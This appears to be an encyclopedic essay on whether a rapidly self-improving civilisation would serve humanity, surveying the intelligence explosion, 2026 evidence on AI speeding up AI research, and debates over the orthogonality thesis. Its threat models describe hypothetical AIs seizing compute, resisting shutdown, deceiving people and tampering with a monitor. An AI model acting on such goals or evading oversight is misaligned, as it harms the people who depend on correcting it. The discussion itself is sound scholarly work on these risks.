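# Why a civilisation undergoing rapid self-improvement might not be friendly to humanity

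## Self-improvement, goals and what "friendly" means

A self-improving civilisation is a society whose gains in ability speed up its further gains. The improvement may come from AI systems or from firms, states and markets, and will probably come from a mixture. Such a civilisation is friendly to humanity if its results are good for people, whatever its feelings or intentions, so a society in which nobody wishes people harm can still be unfriendly. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether very fast self-improvement would turn out well, mostly with AI in mind. The case for pessimism has two main strands, one about the goals of very capable machines and the other about competition and the reasons institutions have for looking after people.

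Mild self-improvement is old. Steelmakers sell steel to toolmakers, who sell back machines that make better steel. The worry is about much faster loops of this kind.

### From Good to the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The best-known version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could then design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reproduces the passage in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*.

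Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. MIRI borrows the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition does not specify what those goals are.

Good's argument also leaves open whether one machine, or one laboratory, would keep the gains to itself. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008, in a long series of blog posts that MIRI collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI's rapid self-improvement.) Hanson started from the fact that people use some types of tool to improve others, and that this aid sometimes runs in a circle back to the first type. When the circle is short and the aid is strong, the whole set of tools can improve in a burst. Most bursts soon end, and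 Hanson counted no more than three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps such a burst private until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed without displacing much. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. The gains from farming and industry spread widely because information leaked and competitors could copy it. Hanson asked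 why a small AI project should fare better than UberTool.

In his comments on these posts, Yudkowsky pointed to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought recursivity and accumulating advantages explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team did not. Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI could seize computing power and defend it against rivals.

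This disagreement matters because, if the gains stay inside one project, the future depends heavily on what that project's AI aims at. If the gains spread through the whole economy, no single set of aims is decisive, and we have to ask where the economy as a whole is heading.

### The AI route and the institutional route

Self-improvement can happen through AI or through institutions. A programmer might ask an AI assistant to speed up the software that trains AI models. The next assistant then arrives sooner and is better at speeding up that software. In the institutional case, a supermarket chain might study its till records to learn what sells, then cut its prices and draw more customers, whose purchases give it more records to study. Its rivals copy the method or go out of business. The trade as a whole gets better at selling groceries, even though nobody in the chain has become cleverer,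 and each round of improvement helps bring about the next.

This distinction does not exactly match the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky, since AI could also improve in thousands of firms at once. The routes also soon become connected, because the supermarket buys the AI, and the AI company builds it largely because of pressure from competitors.

### How far AI now speeds up AI research

For Good, the loop was a thought experiment, but part of it now exists. *When AI builds itself* gives internal figures for May 2026 from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic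 also asks each new model to make the same small AI training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

People were still better at judging what to work on. Anthropic had Claude models suggest a next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

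Later figures point the same way. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released an outside assessment, for which its staff had spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and employees. Its main finding, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*, was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR believed that AI's own help was much of the reason. The estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's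 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so they must improve perhaps two and a half to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and a laboratory has no extra computing power, progress rises only with the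 square root of labour, so finding better algorithms two to three times as fast would take four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that about ten times the labour would be needed, but calls the figure very uncertain.

### Thorstad's growth objection

Speeding up research for a year falls far short of an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that such an explosion is not credible. He takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control human destiny. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the claim about growth.

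Intelligence would have to grow extraordinarily fast. At 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that would take twenty years. Proponents have therefore often assumed hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad points out that real quantities can follow such a curve for a while and then stop following it. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the growth of world population but implied that the population would be infinite by 2026.

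Thorstad also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware only by putting in much more money and labour, while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks using machines as the researchers would not help much, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Bottlenecks are another reason to expect a slowdown. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster.

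The evidence from 2026 weakens this case somewhat without refuting it. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic itself describes code review as a bottleneck, because Claude produces code faster than people can review it. A year or so of doubled progress at a single company is also little evidence that growth could continue through several orders of magnitude, which Thorstad doubts.

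A defender of the worry has a better reply, which is that it requires only that systems change faster than people can correct them, not that there be an explosion. Suppose a legislature takes two years to notice a fault in a system and pass a remedy, while developers replace the system every six months. The remedy then fits a system four generations out of date. Anthropic observes that greater intelligence would not let people hold an election before the constitution allows one, or learn early what a drug does over decades of use. The company offers these limits as a reason to expect daily life to change more slowly than the laboratories do, but they are equally a reason to expect correction to lag.

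Thorstad leaves room for the reply, conceding that diminishing returns may be no severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and in a footnote sets aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. Bottlenecks are also less reassuring than they look, because the one Anthropic has run into is human checking of a machine's work, and a company in a race has an incentive to cut back on that checking. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

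So the objection seriously weakens the claim that one machine would leave everyone behind within days, but it weakens the broader concern much less. That concern rests on a weaker premise, though, which doesn't by itself show that rapid change would be harmful. Fast change in a good direction needs no correcting, so the argument also needs a reason to think that the civilisation's goals would take it in a bad one.

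### Goals, and three ways of doing harm

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. Someone who saves money to buy a piano so they can play music has two instrumental goals (the money and the piano) and perhaps one final goal (playing music). A machine or a firm can "want" something in this sense without feeling anything. A chess program works towards checkmate in the sense that it picks moves that tend to lead to it. The goal system of an agent or institution is everything that determines which outcomes it works towards. A firm's goal system includes its bonus scheme, its shareholders and the law, which together may produce an aim that none of its employees has personally.

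The word "friendly" has caused some confusion. Hanson treated the question of whether one competitor might come to dominate the rest as a question about its friendliness. Yudkowsky objected that the word refers to final goals and behaviour, so a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. MIRI defines a friendly AI by its effect, as one that is good rather than bad for humanity. This definition is more useful for a whole civilisation, because a market has no private intentions to examine. It also distinguishes being powerful from being harmful, as Yudkowsky wanted.

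Bad effects can come from malice, indifference or incompetence, and MIRI has an example of each. A malicious machine aims to exterminate humanity. An indifferent one has some unrelated project and diverts to it the resources that keep people alive. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In the case of incompetence, designers who sincerely want people to be happy instruct a machine to maximise human happiness, and it finds that the easiest way is to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. The designers are the incompetent ones here, since the machine is very capable but indifferent to everything they forgot to mention.

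### The two arguments in outline

Rapid self-improvement matters to both main arguments for pessimism because it increases the harm a mistake could do and leaves less time to correct it. Neither argument relies on malice or needs Good's intelligence explosion. The argument from goals runs as follows.

1. Intelligence does not fix goals: more or less any level of it could go with more or less any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
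2. Most possible goals omit what people need.
3. The goals that people actually build into machines and institutions may be among them.
4. Capable pursuit of such goals takes what people depend on, such as land, energy and materials.

Therefore a self-improving civilisation may ruin people's prospects without anyone in it wishing them harm.

The argument from selection starts from competition and does not require any machine to have strange goals.

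1. Competition rewards what wins, whether or not it is good for people.
2. Institutions serve people largely because they need them, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
3. That need may end, if machines come to do the work more cheaply.

Therefore competition may carry institutions away from serving people, who would lose their influence step by step, a process known as gradual disempowerment.

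## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

The argument from goals begins with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that, in principle, an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have almost any final goal. The paper describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

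The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits it to a 2003 work by Bostrom. An unintelligent paperclip maximiser might just bend wire, while a highly intelligent one might study metallurgy, make money on the stock market to pay for factories, and eventually turn the whole Earth, including the people who built it, into paperclips. Greater intelligence makes it better at getting paperclips without giving it a reason to want anything else.

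Bostrom thinks we misjudge artificial minds because we compare them with human ones. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly the same design, so their minds were very alike compared with the full range of possible minds, even though the two seem about as different as people can be. Bostrom also borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as though a giant insect would be attracted to human women. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because it evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these and might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

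The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent also has a goal only if it uses that goal in its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. These limits apply to simple agents with complicated goals, so they do not rule out a highly intelligent agent with a trivial goal. Bostrom's other exception is an agent that can alter itself and strongly wants to be less intelligent, since it might not stay intelligent for long.

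### What if Hume was wrong?

One argument for the thesis draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that an antibiotic will cure an infection. She will take the drug only if she has some further motive, such as wanting to be cured. On the Humean view, moral beliefs work in the same way, so a machine could know everything about right and wrong without acting on it. This is a reply to opponents of the thesis who might argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe, for instance, that cruelty is wrong, and that this belief would move it to act.

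The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view still dominant, but Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, Thomas Scanlon and other prominent philosophers reject it. Bostrom therefore describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

The agent might have another desire that is stronger than its moral motive. Suppose a paperclip maximiser believes it ought to spare a town, and this belief gives it some motive to do so. It will still demolish the town if its desire for paperclips is stronger. Few philosophers would find this strange, since apparently all of them now reject the idea that moral motives ordinarily override all others.

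Alternatively, some beliefs may motivate an agent on their own, but an agent could have any level of intelligence and never acquire them. Or engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. It might generate plans, score them and carry out the one with the highest score.

Ruling out all these possibilities would be hard, because an opponent would have to show that high intelligence guarantees the right moral beliefs, that these beliefs outweigh every competing desire, and that no highly intelligent system could do without beliefs and desires. Bostrom does not prove that any of the possibilities is real, only that the thesis could be true even if Hume's theory of motivation is false. It is a further question whether intelligence tends to bring moral insight, even if it does not guarantee it.

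### The hedonist and his Tuesdays

Some goals seem so senseless that we hesitate to call anyone who has them intelligent. Bostrom discusses an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A hedonist cares about the quality of all his future experiences, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain and pleasure in the normal way. In an interview, Parfit (1995) explained that this man would choose great agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday. He has a reason not to prefer the agony, because it will be much worse, and no reason to prefer it just because it will fall on a Tuesday. A blog post, *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), makes the related objection that the preference is arbitrary because it fails to treat like cases alike.

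Suppose the hedonist needs an operation. He can have it on Wednesday with an anaesthetic and be a little sore afterwards, or on Tuesday without one. He chooses Tuesday, and he has made no factual mistake, because he knows exactly how much it will hurt. He may also be excellent at comparing surgeons, getting a good price and arranging the journey. If intelligence is only a matter of finding means to ends, he can be very intelligent.

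On Tuesday morning, however, he will want to cancel, so on Monday he has to make sure that he can't. The philosopher Sharon Street observes that the man's earlier and later selves would in effect be in conflict. This could make him a worse planner, and so a poor example of high intelligence with a strange goal. Street also considers a man who stays indifferent during Tuesday itself. He may be detached from the pain, like a monk walking on hot coals, in which case he hardly suffers and his choice begins to look sensible.

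Richard Chappell replied to Street in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) with a cleaner version of the example. Chappell's hedonist has the same psychology all week, and his preferences refer to Tuesday as such. Experimenters offer him moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday. If he picks Tuesday, they will make him believe at the time that it is Wednesday, so that he feels the full agony. A man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays picks the agony, and Chappell finds this choice as irrational as ever.

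This version suits the orthogonality thesis best, although Chappell was not defending the thesis. The man's preferences are stable, so he will not later undo his own plans. If he is still irrational, the fault must lie in what he wants, not in how he pursues it. Bostrom takes no side on whether Parfit is right to call the man irrational. His argument requires only that the man could still be intelligent.

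Someone could insist on a definition of intelligence that includes having sensible goals. The paperclip maximiser would then not count as intelligent, but it would be just as good at acquiring steel. A more serious limitation is that the case concerns an imaginary man. It separates the concept of intelligence from that of having sensible goals, but we need another argument to show that a highly capable agent with a senseless goal could exist.

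### Armstrong's argument in steps

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, tries to supply that argument in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient, and others are too complex to use. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being if it needs five planets' worth of material to write its goal down, or twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. Armstrong sets such goals aside and defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

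A LessWrong commenter on *General Purpose Intelligence* explained why some limit on the complexity of goals is unavoidable. If a goal is a ranking of all possible states of the world, there are uncountably many goals but only countably many descriptions in any language, so nearly all goals are impossible to write down. The commenter suggested that the claim worth defending is "upscalability": if an agent with some goal is possible, so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal. This version is more relevant to a civilisation that keeps improving itself.

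Armstrong begins with ideal agents such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that chooses its actions to maximise the reward it receives over time. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The definition is the same whatever triggers the reward, whether a paperclip leaving a factory or a patient leaving hospital. So, at this level of abstraction, the best possible reasoner can have any measurable goal.

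No computer could run AIXI, and even its computable approximations need impractical amounts of computing power. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online encyclopaedia, points out that an agent of this type can have goals only about its own sensory data, such as the reward signal. It would be hard to rework it to pursue diamonds out in the world. Strictly, then, AIXI illustrates the thesis only for goals of the form "receive this signal", and a faked signal would satisfy a paperclip version's goal just as well as a real one.

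The argument then turns to agents that could physically exist. Suppose an AIXI-like being with unlimited resources wants paperclips and tries to design a machine that would pursue them in our world. If it succeeds, the machine is possible, because whether a design works does not depend on who drew it up. Armstrong lists what someone must believe to deny this: that there is a goal no efficient real-world algorithm could have, that a human society with a million years and vast resources would fail to build an efficient agent with that goal, and that neither training nor evolution could ever produce one. Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but admits that they all follow from the first. The list therefore shows how much the denial implies, but adds no independent evidence against it. The thought experiment also leaves open whether the best paperclip-maker that can exist in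 our world would be as capable as the best agent with some other goal.

Armstrong then considers AI of roughly human ability, assuming people can build it. If its design has a separate place for a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), the engineers can write in a different one. Neural networks have no such place, so Armstrong offers other methods. People have had an enormous range of goals, and if we can build human-level AI, we could presumably build one with any goal that some person has had. People's instrumental goals are even more varied. Someone with a gun to their head will push buttons in any order they are told to, and is no less intelligent for it. Armstrong suggests building the roles of gunman and captive into one program, where a simple monitor measures progress towards the goal and punishes a cleverer component when progress is poor. This works only while the cleverer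 component cannot tamper with the monitor, although Armstrong thinks that a human-like component would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own.

Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable in the case of superhuman AI, because the process that produces such a machine might push its goals in one direction. Under the rival claim, convergence, every superintelligence that people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Designers who wanted a machine with almost any other goal would then fail, even if they knew about the convergence and did all they could to prevent it. Armstrong also argues from oracles, which are superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips could ask an oracle which of its options would yield the most, and together they would form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser.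 Anyone who rejects the thesis must therefore deny that oracles are possible.

An opponent who believes that knowledge and values develop together would probably accept that consequence, so the oracle argument will not persuade them. But they would still have to explain why nobody could use a superintelligence's predictions for a different purpose. Every superintelligence has to predict the results of its actions, and it is hard to see what would prevent this. Armstrong claims to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but not to have proved it. He says its relevance for AI designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

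### Getting paid for paperclips

Arbital has a more direct argument, which also addresses the gap about efficiency. Suppose rich aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would estimate how many paperclips each possible plan would produce and look for a plan π with a high expected number, E[U | π], where U is the number of paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face exactly the same problem, so it could solve it in the same way.

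The article distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips. In the strong form, such an agent also need not have a twisted or inefficient design, so pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

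Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use titanium cubes to make the same point in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who must sell tiny cubes to feed their family would not stop just because cubes are boring, and neither would a mind whose actions depended only on the number of cubes.

A person who makes paperclips for money is also curious, sociable and afraid of going hungry, and these traits may help make people competent. An agent that cared only about paperclips might neglect electromagnetism because it saw no connection between the two. Arbital replies that if we can see that physics would eventually lead to more paperclips, an equally intelligent agent can see it too, and will study physics for that reason. This seems right for benefits that the agent can foresee. It is less convincing for unexpected discoveries, which people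 have often made out of curiosity, though an agent could learn from experience that aimless exploration is useful.

The payment argument is much better than the argument from the size of the space of minds. If some minds may want paperclips because there are vastly many possible minds, then some may also believe that 2 + 2 = 5 for the same reason. A commenter on the article compares the size argument to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. Arbital accepts that size alone supports only a very weak form of the thesis. The payment argument does better because believing false arithmetic would make an agent's predictions worse, whereas wanting paperclips would not.

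*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that it would be at a disadvantage. As its understanding of physics deepened, it would have to keep translating the crude human notion of a paperclip into its new picture of the world. Competitors that simply sought power and intelligence would not have to do this and might overtake it. If correct, this argument is hardly reassuring, because "a good life for people" is much harder to translate than "paperclip".

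The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar worry in the comments on the Arbital article. He thought the thesis very likely if it allowed an agent with an arbitrary goal to be half as efficient as its rivals, but even then he considered 99% confidence too high. If the thesis failed, he expected it to fail for human values sooner than for paperclips, because complex goals may take slightly more work to pursue. He also estimated that if two projects compete to take over the world, and their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two either way, a project that is 5% less productive on average still has about a 48% chance of winning. Over a longer contest, luck averages out and the 5% matters more.

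### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength.

1. Highly intelligent minds with almost any final goal are possible.
2. Such minds need not be contorted or inefficient.
3. The methods people actually use could produce them.
4. The methods people actually use probably will produce them.

Bostrom claims only that highly intelligent minds with almost any goal are possible, and he notes in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be very hard in practice. Arbital's strong form of the thesis adds that such minds need no convoluted design, and Armstrong argues that people could build them. None of these arguments shows how likely such minds are.

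The fact that a capable system could have a particular goal does not make that goal likely. For example, a programmer can take a strong chess program and reverse the sign of the score it assigns to each position, so that it looks ahead just as skilfully for ways to get itself checkmated. Anyone with the code could make this simple change in a minute. Yet a customer who buys a chess program can be almost certain that it will play to win, because its developers wanted it to win and a few games would have exposed a program that played to lose. To judge which goal a system is likely to have, we need to know what its developers were aiming at, how reliably their methods achieve it, and whether their tests would reveal a failure. Unlike winning at chess, being good for people is hard to define and to check.

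Defenders of the thesis accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it leaves open how easy any particular goal is to instil. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of their supplement, they make a separate claim about what current methods lead to in practice. In 2012 Bostrom expected simple goals, such as counting sand, to be easier to build in than human values, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that modern training most readily instils goals that are complex, weird and unintended. The orthogonality thesis cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides accept it.

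Some critics appear to attack the possibility claim, but their arguments address only the probability claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence completely from values. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a reason to expect certain goals in evolved minds, and perhaps in machines that develop in similar ways, but it does not show that a mind with other goals is impossible.

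The thesis is also confused with a claim about how AIs are built. *Orthogonality is Expensive* takes it to mean that an AI's goals can be cleanly separated from its core intelligence, and calls this a common assumption. A commenter replied that they had not seen the name used this way, and knew the thesis as the claim that for each goal there is some possible AI that would pursue it. That claim could be true even if every such AI needed a completely different design, so the entanglement of goals and intelligence in neural networks is no evidence against it.

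The possibility claim is still useful because it means developers can't rely on high intelligence to rule out terrible goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* draws the suitably modest conclusion that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, then before releasing an AI, however intelligent, we should not be extremely confident that it won't.

### Firms and states

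The thesis is about agents, while a self-improving civilisation consists largely of institutions. Armstrong intends his argument to include committees and corporations that act "in an agent-like way". He also suggests an informal test: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

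Suppose an ice-cream firm loses its main supplier and finds another. A health scare then ruins the ice-cream trade, and the firm switches to frozen vegetables. By Armstrong's test, its goal was profit all along. But the test is too generous. A marble released anywhere in a bowl would also pass, because it always ends up at the bottom, yet it has no goal. Competition can also produce the pattern that a goal would. If unprofitable firms close, most of the firms still trading will be profitable, including any that became so by luck. A more revealing test would be to block a firm's usual way of making money and see whether its managers look for another.

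The orthogonality thesis is even harder to apply to states. A health ministry may be trying to stop people smoking while the finance ministry depends on tobacco tax. Each ministry may have a fairly clear goal even if the state as a whole has none, and the thesis does not apply where there is no stable goal.

Where an institution does have a goal, there is good evidence that competence can serve almost any purpose. Armstrong observes that people will do extreme things for a salary, including organising the logistics of genocide. Skills such as keeping registers and running trains on time can be used to deliver vaccines to every village or to deport people, so an efficient civil service does not prove that a state is benevolent.

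It is less plausible that an institution could pursue strange goals without becoming less effective, because its staff have goals of their own. A firm devoted to filling the world with paperclips would have to pay people to ignore what they care about, guard against sabotage and replace those who resigned. A hospital gets some work without paying for it, because many nurses want their patients to recover. An institution's goals and competence are therefore not fully independent, and the connection tends to benefit people. It lasts only as long as the institution needs its staff, so machines that could do their work would weaken it.

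## Would greater intelligence bring better values?

Many people assume that a more intelligent machine would also behave better. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) describes this as an unspoken assumption and sets the orthogonality thesis against it. Some philosophers and AI researchers defend the assumption openly, arguing that a very intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it, or that it could not become so intelligent without decent values. If either claim is true, a self-improving civilisation would tend to correct its own goals, and we would have less to fear from it.

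### Moral facts

Perhaps right and wrong can be discovered, like the laws of chemistry, and a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them. We need three premises to conclude from this that such a mind would be friendly to humanity.

1. There are objective moral facts. (This is moral realism.)
2. A superintelligence, meaning a mind that far outperforms people in virtually every field, would learn these facts.
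3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. (This is moral internalism.)

Therefore a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) calls a slightly stronger set of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Under these premises, knowing the moral truth compels a sufficiently intelligent agent to act on it, whatever else the agent wants. Häggström, a mathematician, doubts that all the premises are true but thinks we should give them some probability.

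Each premise has respectable support on its own. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. But the argument needs both premises, and if the two opinions were independent, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

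Bostrom grants the first and third premises for the sake of argument and denies the second. He suggests that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning but lack some faculty it would need to understand moral facts fully. Someone born without a sense of smell can learn the chemistry of a perfume and sell it successfully without knowing what customers like about it. Similarly, perhaps nobody can fully grasp why torture is wrong without being able to suffer, and a machine might not be able to. This reply is coherent, but opponents can argue that any highly capable mind would need the missing faculty.

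Suppose instead that the third premise is false, so that moral facts exist but do not motivate. A superintelligence could then know all of them without changing its behaviour. Häggström imagines one that wants only to win at the board game Go and learns that killing everybody would violate the Ten Commandments. Its likely reaction is "Yes, but so what". Such a machine might be the best ethical adviser in history for anyone who already wanted to do right, but it could also use its moral knowledge to win the trust of people it meant to deceive.

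Dung argues that internalism would not help us much even if it were true. Internalists have long had to account for the amoralist, who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. They usually accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They deny only that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. He may just mean "what other people call wrong" when he says "wrong". In the same way, a machine could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalism would imply only that its statement was not a genuine moral judgement.

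A realist might answer that a superintelligence would surely make genuine moral judgements, since otherwise there would be something it failed to understand. But it is hard to see how this failure would hinder it, since it could still predict every moral judgement people make and how they would act on it.

Even a moral superintelligence might not be friendly. If only the total of pleasure minus suffering matters, it would have strong reasons to rebuild all the matter it could reach, including our brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure. Häggström recalls that Bostrom once proposed a compromise in which nearly all the accessible universe goes to this purpose and we keep the Milky Way. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reject the standard case for AI risk. They do not advocate human extinction, but even they think there are some arguments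 that it would be ethically best.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon's own objection is that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They set out the case like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Therefore superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

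Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching goals that someone else has supplied. They can find no single meaning that makes both premises true, and an argument that changes the meaning of a term partway through is invalid.

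Existing Go programs, for instance, play far better than any person and endanger nobody, because they model nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to look beyond it and notice that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it could not win if someone switched it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can take this wider view would never wonder whether winning at Go is important. People easily question whether winning matters. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose, because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. It seems arbitrary to assume that the machine could realise that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than Go.

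Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But it would not have changed its goal yet, so it would compare the two by how many paperclips each would lead to. In most situations, it would therefore keep the goal of making paperclips.

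The paperclip maximiser would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines it captured by a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses to adopt this goal, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as a mountain. The maximiser works out which choice yields more paperclips and rewrites its goal. It had therefore been able to reflect and change all along, but had no reason to.

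Häggström deals with the supposedly missing thoughts in a similar way. He argues that the Go machine can consider whether killing people is bad, but that the idea is false by the machine's own standard, and intelligence helps a mind avoid false beliefs. This argument works only if no standard exists independently of the machine's goals, so the dispute again depends on whether moral realism is true, as Häggström acknowledges. He also admits some circularity. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and would have wanted them only until it found something worthier. That answer assumes that a highly intelligent mind can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what his opponents dispute.

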